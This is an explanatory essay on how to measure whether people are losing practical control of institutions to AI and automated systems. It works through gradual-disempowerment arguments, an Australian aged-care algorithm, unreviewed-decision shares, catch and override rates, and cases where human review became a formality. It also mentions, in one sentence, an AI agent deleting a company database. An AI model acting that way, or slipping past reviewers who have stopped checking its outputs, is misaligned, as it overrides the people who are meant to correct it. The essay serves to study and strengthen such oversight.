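# How to measure whether humans are losing practical control of institutions to AI

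## What it means to lose practical control of an institution

Governments, banks, hospitals and companies now leave many decisions, or most of the work behind those decisions, to software. People nearly always keep formal authority over these institutions, meaning the recognised right to make or overrule their decisions. Practical control is the ability to set an institution's goals, see what it is doing and change what it does in time to matter. People can keep formal authority for years after losing practical control. Some researchers expect AI to cause this in many institutions at once, through a long series of small delegations rather than a sudden takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment. The main candidates for measuring whether this is happening are the share of decisions that no person reviews, how effective the reviewers are, who can determine an outcome, how much skill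 people keep without the machine, and how long it takes to stop a process and undo its effects.

### The aged-care assessors

An older Australian who wants government-funded help at home first sees an assessor. The assessor asks about health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. An official called an assessment delegate then decides the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act.

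According to papers that Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, assessors must in practice accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. The rules in force since 1 November 2025 do not let the delegate approve any other level. The software still has an override button, but the department reserves it for short-term programmes and residential care. An assessor who used it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 would have to type in a reason, and the department monitors such cases and raises them with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract. HelloCare (2025), a trade publication, reports that earlier guidance, from May 2025, let assessors adjust the results.

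The department argues, reasonably, that people with similar needs should get the same money whoever assesses them, and it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments for that purpose. Anyone unhappy with a classification has 28 days to ask for a review. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman objected that assessors cannot replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were right, or how often they were wrong. Accuracy matters less to the question of control, because the delegate who signs a classification has equally little say in it whether it is right or wrong.

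The officials lost control of the decision because a rule made the tool's output binding, not because the software was sophisticated. The department maintains that the tool is not AI, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as a rules-based algorithm.

### Four requirements for control

Measuring a loss of control requires a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for never giving one. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, where the goals must not be a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because the win was luck.

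Under this definition, control always belongs to someone, at some level. The Australian assessors lost control of funding levels, while the ministers and officials who wrote the rules kept theirs and may well have gained more. Any question about whether people have lost control therefore needs to specify which people, and over what.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements, and each one points to something an outsider could try to count.

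An institution has to be able to set goals and to change them when they stop making sense. For example, a tourist who refuses to change route when the road closes misses the flight and loses the holiday. A public office is in the same position if its managers can no longer change the target that their software pursues. The matching indicator is which people could get a different result if they agreed among themselves (such groups are discussed in a later section as "decisive coalitions").

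Practical control also depends on a control loop, in which an institution senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. A break at any point is enough to lose control. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from people who use its app, and so cuts services for elderly passengers missing from that data. Several indicators measure parts of this loop. The unreviewed share is the fraction of consequential decisions that take effect without a person examining them. A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on people, or commits the institution to a course that is hard to change. The catch rate, the fraction of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, measures how effective the review is. Reversal time measures how long the institution needs to notice a fault, stop the process and restore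 an acceptable state.

Chin and colleagues take their next requirement, "requisite variety", from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It means capacity. For example, a heater that copes with an ordinary winter but not with a blizzard does not control the temperature of the room. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. The Australian assessors, for example, have the training to reach a different classification and a button for it, but the rules keep them from using either. In other institutions, staff may lose the capacity itself as they forget how to do tasks they no longer perform. Tests of unaided skill would detect this loss, as would measuring fallback coverage, the fraction of normal demand that staff could handle with the automated system switched off.

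The last requirement is alignment, which means that the parts of an institution pursue goals that serve the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, because it does not steer their lorries itself. Software can also fail this requirement. Chin and colleagues cite the Dutch benefits system, which wrongly flagged applicants for fraud. Alignment is the hardest of the four to measure, because it requires an independent judgment of what the right decision would have been. A seeded-error test can partly help. The tester places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers find. The result gives some indication of whether people would notice a misaligned system, but not of how misaligned the system is.

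No institution fully meets all four requirements, and Chin and colleagues say that absolute control does not exist. The indicators can only measure degrees of control.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that humans are likely to lose control of institutions. They argue that economies and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere, and partly because institutions have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. That need gave institutions a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. An economy that depends this much on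 people's work and spending cannot move very far from what they want.

If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to serve people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. A union has less leverage over an employer that can replace its members with machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may follow an institution's bad incentives more effectively than people did, and that problems spread between systems, since economic power can buy political influence, which can then protect that economic power. If this process runs its full course, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

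A ministry with several thousand clerks, for example, depends on their cooperation. Clerks notice absurd cases, delay carrying out orders that look unlawful, and sometimes contact journalists. These checks aren't on any organisation chart, so a minister who automates the clerks' work can remove them without deciding to.

Each decision to delegate work to AI can be sensible. A firm that insists on close human oversight works more slowly and has higher costs, so competitors that drop the oversight gain on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect these competitors to eventually displace the firms that keep it. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms stop training people for a task and workers stop learning it because they expect AI to take it over. This makes the next delegation easier to justify.

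EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future rather than a measured outcome. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that the need for human labour kept institutions decent, which is also the hardest part to test. They acknowledge this, remarking that nobody has yet seen institutions without this form of alignment.

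The main reason for doubt is that people have always delegated to experts, markets and machines, and have usually ended up with more control over the things they cared about. A minister with a statistical office knows more about the country than one without. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move the flock without directing any individual sheep. They also draw on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that giving up control at a lower level can secure it at a higher one. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a research team will probably get worse research.

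Kulveit and colleagues agree that earlier technology made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, and that workers moved on to more complex ones. But they argue that AI may take over the more complex tasks as well. A calculator did the arithmetic but left a person to work out what was worth calculating, and current AI systems increasingly do both.

The doubt seems strong enough to rule out any indicator that merely counts delegations, but it does not refute the thesis. The shepherd loses nothing important by delegating as long as the shepherd can still see the flock and call off the dog. The two sides disagree about whether AI will also take over the monitoring and the power to intervene. The Australian department could make the shepherd's argument, saying that it gave up the assessors' discretion to gain consistent funding within a limited budget. That may be true, but to know,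 somebody would have to find out how often the algorithm puts people at the wrong level.

### Control of what, and by whom

Much of the literature uses "loss of control" to mean that an AI system's operators can no longer constrain it. Losing control of an institution is a separate event, and either can happen without the other. As far as anyone has reported, the Australian algorithm does exactly what its designers specified, yet the assessors have no say. If a company's AI agent deletes a database and the staff restore it from a backup within the hour, they have lost control of the agent but not of the company. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control even when no AI gains any, for instance when large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence overwhelm a court.

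It also matters who gained the control that officials lost. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate is mostly about AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they want equal attention for the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves. The historian Jill Lepore raises the first concern in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), where she warns of an "artificial state" in which technology owners put corporate control ahead of democratic government. An official could not tell these situations apart, since in both the official receives an answer and cannot change it. In Australia, control instead moved up to the people who write the rules and who answer to Parliament. An indicator that records only the official's powerlessness cannot distinguish these cases, so it also has to record who could have changed the result.

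### Temporary dependence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three steps to permanent disempowerment: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Only the last step makes the loss permanent. The paper argues that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome while people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

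By that standard, Australia is a long way from permanent loss. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report has since called for a human override as well. The opposition has put forward a bill to create one, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Recovery looks possible but slow, because that narrow route is due to open fourteen months after the rule it is meant to soften.

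People can check whether they still have ways to regain control of an institution, how long those ways take, and whether that time is increasing. They cannot directly observe that a loss of control is permanent, because they would have to wait forever to confirm that they never regain it.

### What a good indicator needs

It would be convenient to have a single number. Sienicki and Sienicki write one down, a gap between the consequential capabilities of AI and society's capacity to control them:

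$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

They then concede that neither quantity on the right side of the formula has an agreed measure, so the formula only summarizes a concern. Even if the gap widens, control may still be adequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with. A usable measure will have to be narrower.

A measure of lost control also needs a defined numerator and denominator. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review since the Australian tool became mandatory in November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. These are counts, not rates, and the law, the funding programme and the publicity all changed along with the tool, so the increase alone doesn't show that the tool decides badly. The outcomes of the reviews are more informative, but the rate depends on the denominator.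 By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 of the original decisions and varied or set aside 132, and most of the remaining requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions it either affirmed or altered, or 22% of all the requests it finalised. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people choose whether to complain, and hardly anyone complains of receiving too much.

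Next, the measure has to track control, not just the use of AI. The share of staff who use an AI tool doesn't do this, because a doctor may consult one all day and overrule it freely, while the Australian assessors are constrained by a tool that its owner does not class as AI. Override rates are harder to interpret. If assessors stop overriding the algorithm, it may have improved, or they may have noticed that the department is monitoring overrides.

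Finally, the warning has to come early enough to act on. Chin and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between leading indicators, which help predict a change, and lagging ones, which confirm it afterwards. Review requests are a lagging indicator, because the count rises only after someone has received a classification, disagreed with it and written in. The share of home-support classifications that an official had the power to change was a leading indicator. It was zero on the first day of the new rules, and anyone who read the assessment manual could have worked that out. But the share doesn't measure harm, and on that first day nobody could yet say whether anyone had received the wrong level of care.

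## Counting consequential decisions made without human review

The simplest of the proposed indicators is the unreviewed share. If an institution makes $N$ consequential decisions in a month, and $U$ of them take effect before anyone has examined them, the share is

$$S = \frac{U}{N}$$

Two honest people could report very different figures for the same office, depending on what they count. Suppose a benefits office uses one software system to decide 100,000 applications a month. The system approves 90,000 without human review and marks the other 10,000 for refusal. Staff review 6,000 of the refusals before the letters go out, and the other 4,000 go out unreviewed. The unreviewed share is then 94% of all decisions, but 40% of refusals. If the office has 50 software systems and only this one issues decisions without human review, the share is 2% of systems.

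All of these figures are correct, but the 2% is the least useful because it doesn't reflect how much work each system does. If the office bought another 50 programs to transcribe phone calls, the figure would fall to 1%, even though the office treated applicants exactly as before.

The 94% has a different fault, which is that it treats a refusal that leaves someone without an income as equal to a routine approval. A weighted version corrects this. Give each decision $i$ a weight $w_i$ for how much is at stake, and let $u_i$ be 1 if nobody examined the decision and 0 if somebody did:

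$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The office's weighted share is 68% if a refusal counts ten times as much as an approval, and 49% if it counts fifty times as much.

| What the office counts | Unreviewed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions, equally | 94,000 | 100,000 | 94% |
| All decisions, with refusals weighted tenfold | 130,000 | 190,000 | 68% |
| Refusals only | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
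| Software systems | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Weights also affect how much a manager can lower the unreviewed share by adding reviewers. Suppose the office has enough staff to review 4,000 more cases a month. The unweighted share falls from 94% to 90% whether they review 4,000 easy approvals or all 4,000 unreviewed refusals. With the tenfold weight on refusals, reviewing the approvals lowers the share only from 68% to 66%, while reviewing the refusals lowers it to 47%.

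There are no agreed weights. A draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) comes closest to a starting point. It lists the size of the harm and whether it is reversible among the factors that determine when a business must offer human review, and it presumes that review is required when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. These factors help to rank decisions but don't supply numbers. An office that publishes a weighted share should therefore also publish the separate shares for approvals and refusals, so that readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own.

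### What counts as one decision

Most institutional decisions have several steps, and the share depends on which step the office counts. In one of the Colorado draft's examples, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants to interview. This could count as one decision (the shortlist) or 87 (one per applicant). If a manager glances at the 10 names and agrees, the employer could report that a person reviewed its only decision, although nobody has looked at the 77 applicants it turned down. Counting one decision per person affected avoids this.

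These decisions are harder to count when the steps happen in different organisations. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what SCHUFA knew about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

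The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The version the court applied gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has one of these effects. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, but the parties disputed whether a score is a decision.

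The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain the score to the customer because it generally doesn't know how the company calculated it.

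If a bank's employees sign 1,000 refusals a month, each after a low score, the unreviewed share is 0% when the signature counts as the decision and 100% when the score does. Which one to count depends on how the bank behaves, because the court relied on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The same score could be a decision at this bank and only evidence at another bank that reads payslips and often lends to people with low scores. A lender can check which description fits by calculating from its own records how often a low score ended in refusal.

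### Which decisions are consequential

Article 22 covers favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, as long as the effect is legal or similarly significant. The UK has kept that wording for most purposes but changed the rules for such decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation may now usually make significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

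The Act has a separate definition of a significant decision for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, which counts only *adverse* effects. The general definition includes the benefits office's 90,000 automatic approvals, which puts the unreviewed share of its significant decisions at 94%. Applying the police definition would exclude those approvals and lower the share to 40%.

American states have tended to define consequential decisions by listing the areas of life they affect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes routine scheduling, advertising, content moderation, and technologies used for fraud prevention. Because of the fraud-prevention exclusion, a system like the Dutch one that wrongly flagged benefit applicants could fall outside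 the definition, at least until someone cut off a payment because of it.

California's list is shorter. Its regulations omit insurance and public benefits, apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and cover only the "provision or denial" of a service (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Under these rules, the benefits office would have no significant decisions, so its unreviewed share would be undefined.

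Neither state's rules have taken effect yet. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but never put it into force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the same date as the deadline for the detailed rules, and the office scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. California's regulations also take effect on 1 January 2027.

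The US federal government classifies uses of AI instead of individual decisions. A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to meet minimum risk-management standards for these uses. The phrase "principal basis" has a similar effect to "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA case, since an agency can't avoid the label just by having an official sign the result. But the label applies to a whole system, so it doesn't show how many people the system affects each year.

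Another limitation of the European, British and state laws is that they cover only decisions about particular people. This matters more for institutional control than for privacy. A decision can also be consequential because it commits the institution to a course that is hard to change, and nobody has a right to be told when, for example, a program sets a hospital's staffing levels for the next year. An institution may make only a dozen such decisions a year, too few for a percentage to mean much, so it would do better to list each one and state who examined it.

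### What counts as review

The most permissive test is in the part of the UK Act that covers the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If the benefits office held every decision on a supervisor's screen for an hour before release, its unreviewed share under this test would fall from 94% to 0%, even if the supervisor never looked at the decisions.

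For everyone else, the Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define the phrase, though anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Keystone Law, a British law firm, advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation on 31 March 2026. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently, so two offices' figures may not be comparable even though both follow the same law. The government can also declare by regulation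 that a particular arrangement does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, which could change an office's unreviewed share even if its staff work as before.

California's rules are more specific. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision on that basis. The Australian aged-care assessments show why the test should include authority. Officials sign the classifications for ongoing home support but can't change the algorithm's result. The unreviewed share of those classifications is therefore 0% if a signature counts as review, but 100% by California's standard.

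Colorado has the most demanding definition of human review. Reviewers must have authority and training, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". The department's August draft would also bar automated tools from helping with the review. But the law gives people this review only after a bad outcome, if they request it, and as far as is commercially reasonable. A company could honour every request and still have an unreviewed share of 100%, because each decision would take effect before anyone looked at it. The August draft would have companies suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, but this would not help people who never request one.

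The draft also counts something as human review that many people would not. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, but doesn't examine the rest of the customer's circumstances. This review could catch a software malfunction but not a badly chosen cut-off.

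Even with a strict definition, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer did any reviewing. Colorado's interim draft of 6 October presumes that software materially influenced a decision if it produced an output about a person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software would also trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with more accurate software.

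For a single decision, Crenshaw is right. Suppose the software and a careful reviewer each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 90.5% of the time, while a reviewer who simply approves everything will agree every time. We can therefore learn almost nothing from one agreement about which kind of reviewer it was. The difference is easier to see over many cases. In the benefits office's 6,000 examined refusals, the careful reviewer would disagree with the software about 570 times, and the one who approves everything never would. But people and software often make mistakes on the same cases, which would make a careful reviewer disagree less often. Low disagreement is therefore a reason to test the reviewers, but it doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention.

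Time records are a cruder check. The August draft would require companies to record timestamps for each review, the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. If three employees spent a total of 450 working hours on those 6,000 refusals, they averaged four and a half minutes on each. Whether this is enough depends on the file. If the average were ten seconds, the office should count those cases as unreviewed.

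### What public registers record

Very little published data can fill in this formula. The largest public source is the US government's yearly inventory of AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the latest inventory, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) adds that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half.

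The growth rate is uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which would make the increase 69%. NASA reported 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, a news site covering government technology. That implies NASA listed about 18 uses a year earlier and accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase from the lower baseline. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who had analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the overall increase probably reflected both greater AI use and better reporting, as well as NASA's jump.

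Coverage is uneven too. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify that they use common commercial AI products instead of listing each one, and the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from certifying. Agencies must list high-impact uses individually, which is the right priority, but FedScoop found that how they disclose these uses varies substantially. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to the minimum standards. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that some agencies in the Justice Department had not finished the required assessments. It also quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complaining that the department's entries were too vague to show how good the tools were or who was checking them.

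The bigger problem is that each entry describes a use of AI, so a program that summarises emails and one that screens benefit claims each add one to the total. The inventory doesn't give the number of decisions each system makes, how many go against the person, or how many an official examined first. Nobody could use it to work out what share of even one agency's decisions go unreviewed. The 105% could mean that federal agencies have handed over a great many decisions, or almost none.

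The Netherlands and the UK also publish registers (the Dutch Algorithm Register and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard) in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. They aren't limited to AI, so they can include rules-based tools like Australia's, which an AI inventory could omit however many people they affect. But they too have one record per tool, so they show that a tool exists but not how much an office depends on it. The Bank of England's survey of AI in financial firms, covered in a later section, also counts uses. No register can show how many systems officials never entered in it. To estimate that number, an auditor would have to take a sample of decision letters and trace each one back to whatever software produced it.

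Offices probably hold most of the missing numbers already. A system that issues decisions has to record each one to send the letter or make the payment, and a system that passes cases to staff usually records who closed them. Adding four fields to each entry (decisions per year, refusals, decisions examined before taking effect, and decisions reversed later) would be enough to estimate roughly what share of decisions go unreviewed. Offices would still need a common definition of review to count the decisions examined before taking effect.

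### When a rising share is harmless

A rising unreviewed share may only mean that software is handling routine work well. Suppose staff at the benefits office used to examine every application, and people with straightforward claims waited six weeks for their money. Now the software approves those claims within a minute, and staff spend their time on refusals. The unreviewed share has risen from 0% to 94%, but hardly anyone would want to go back. The share can also rise when the office changes nothing. If twice as many people with straightforward claims apply and the number of refusals stays the same, the share rises from 94% to 97%.

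In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies how AI could erode human agency, says that thousands or millions of sensible delegations could add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything." Boudreaux therefore wants to track trends, including how much time people have to decide and whether an AI system handles one task or many.

This is a good argument for keeping the count, but it doesn't show that a high count is bad. Harmless delegations become harmful in large numbers only if something else goes wrong as they accumulate, such as the software making serious mistakes that nobody notices, or the office losing the staff who could take the work back. The unreviewed share measures how much depends on the software being right. To find out whether it is right, the office needs separate error rates for each kind of decision.

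Suppose 1% of the automatic approvals and 5% of the unexamined refusals are wrong. Each month, 900 people would get money they aren't entitled to and 200 would wrongly get nothing. The combined error rate would be only 1.2%, which obscures the higher rate among refusals. Whether 5% is acceptable depends partly on how often staff wrongly refuse people when they decide similar cases themselves. If they do so 8% of the time, sending the 4,000 refusals back to them would lower the unreviewed share but leave more people wrongly without money.

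Averages over a long period can also mislead. Different employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas a fault in the software can affect every similar case until someone finds it. An office could have a low error rate for the year even if it refused everyone with a particular kind of pension during one week in March. It should therefore check for errors regularly, and look for groups of similar errors as well as counting the total.

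The office would not need to examine everything. It could pick refusals at random each month and have experienced staff decide them again from the original evidence, without seeing the software's conclusions. If the true error rate is around 5%, a sample of about 410 of the 4,000 unexamined refusals would normally be enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. At half an hour each, the checks would take about 205 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. If they take place after the letters have gone out, the unreviewed share stays at 94%.

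## Testing whether human reviewers can catch and correct errors

A person's signature on a decision doesn't show that they could have found a mistake in it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. According to former employees, the doctors then signed denials of the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

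Cigna disputes this account, saying that the software only matches codes and isn't AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that patients have already been treated by the time it checks their claims. Cigna also says its medical directors review the mismatches. Its other points limit how much harm the process could do, but they don't explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

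Appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test was justified.

### How review becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as when a benefits officer refuses an eligible applicant because the software recommended refusal, and errors of omission, such as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when the work is nearly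 always right. An officer who has checked 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Time pressure makes this worse. A later ProPublica article described a 2022 Cigna dashboard that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Debbie Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues writing that they couldn't do the job well in that time. Day also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses, according to the trade publication Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the dashboard's scores to track individual doctors.

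Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs information that didn't come from the software. If the software misreads an applicant's income and the reviewer sees only its summary, a refusal based on that error will look correct. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for automatic denial lacked even the patient's race and gender.

Disagreeing can also have consequences for reviewers, as it does for the Australian aged-care assessors, whose overrides the department monitors. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for officials to accept whatever the machine produces. In Spatola's own research, people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI system later missed even obvious errors. An office that tests its reviewers only during training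 would not detect this.

### Why the override rate misleads

Most offices could calculate an override rate from their existing records. Suppose reviewers see $N$ recommendations, of which $E$ are wrong. They override $O$ of them, and $C$ of these overrides correct a real error. Then

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{O}{N}, \qquad \text{catch rate} = \frac{C}{E}, \qquad \text{false-override rate} = \frac{O - C}{N - E}$$

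The false-override rate is the fraction of correct recommendations that reviewers change. Average review time per case is total review time divided by the number of cases, $N$.

In a hypothetical office, an AI model makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 300 of them wrong. Reviewers override 200 recommendations, and 60 of those overrides correct errors, a catch rate of 20%. The office then buys a better model, which makes 100 errors in the next 10,000 cases. This time reviewers override 60 recommendations, and 50 of those overrides correct errors, a catch rate of 50%.

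| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 100 |
| Overrides | 200 | 60 |
| Real errors corrected | 60 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-override rate | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 380 | 60 |

The override rate fell by more than two-thirds while control improved. In the first arrangement, the reviewers missed 240 errors and introduced 140 of their own, so the office would have made fewer mistakes without them (last row). If every mistake is equally serious, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. With the old model, 30% were right, compared with 83% with the better one.

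*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This would expose an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine, but matching rates don't show that reviewers are catching the errors. With the old model, someone who overrode 300 recommendations at random would match the error rate but catch only about nine of the 300 errors.

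A high override rate can mean that reviewers are adding errors rather than correcting them. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as evidence of meaningful review, but Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that people often override algorithms in harmful ways. For example, American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

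Average review time can also be misleading. An average of four and a half minutes could come from reviewers who study a tenth of the cases for 45 minutes each and click through the rest, so an office should also look at how the times are distributed.

The catch rate is the best of these measures, but the office can't calculate it from ordinary records. Those records don't identify the errors reviewers missed, so the total number of errors, $E$, is unknown. To measure the catch rate, the office has to either independently decide a random sample of cases again or plant a known number of errors.

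### When a real system showed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a planted-error test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

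The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some of its inputs wrongly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Excluding calls where workers had no choice left 11,802 referrals. Workers overrode 34% of all the tool's labels for mandatory investigation, and 43% of the labels that a correct calculation would not have given.

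Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their suspicion was usually justified. When social workers visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, and for 15% of the others.

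The 43% only approximates a catch rate, because a correctly calculated score is still a prediction, and some families with lower scores do need a visit. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Still, the workers were not simply following the tool, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves, where the data were still correct, and because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. The study could not show whether people hired later would do as well, which depends on how much skill they develop without the tool.

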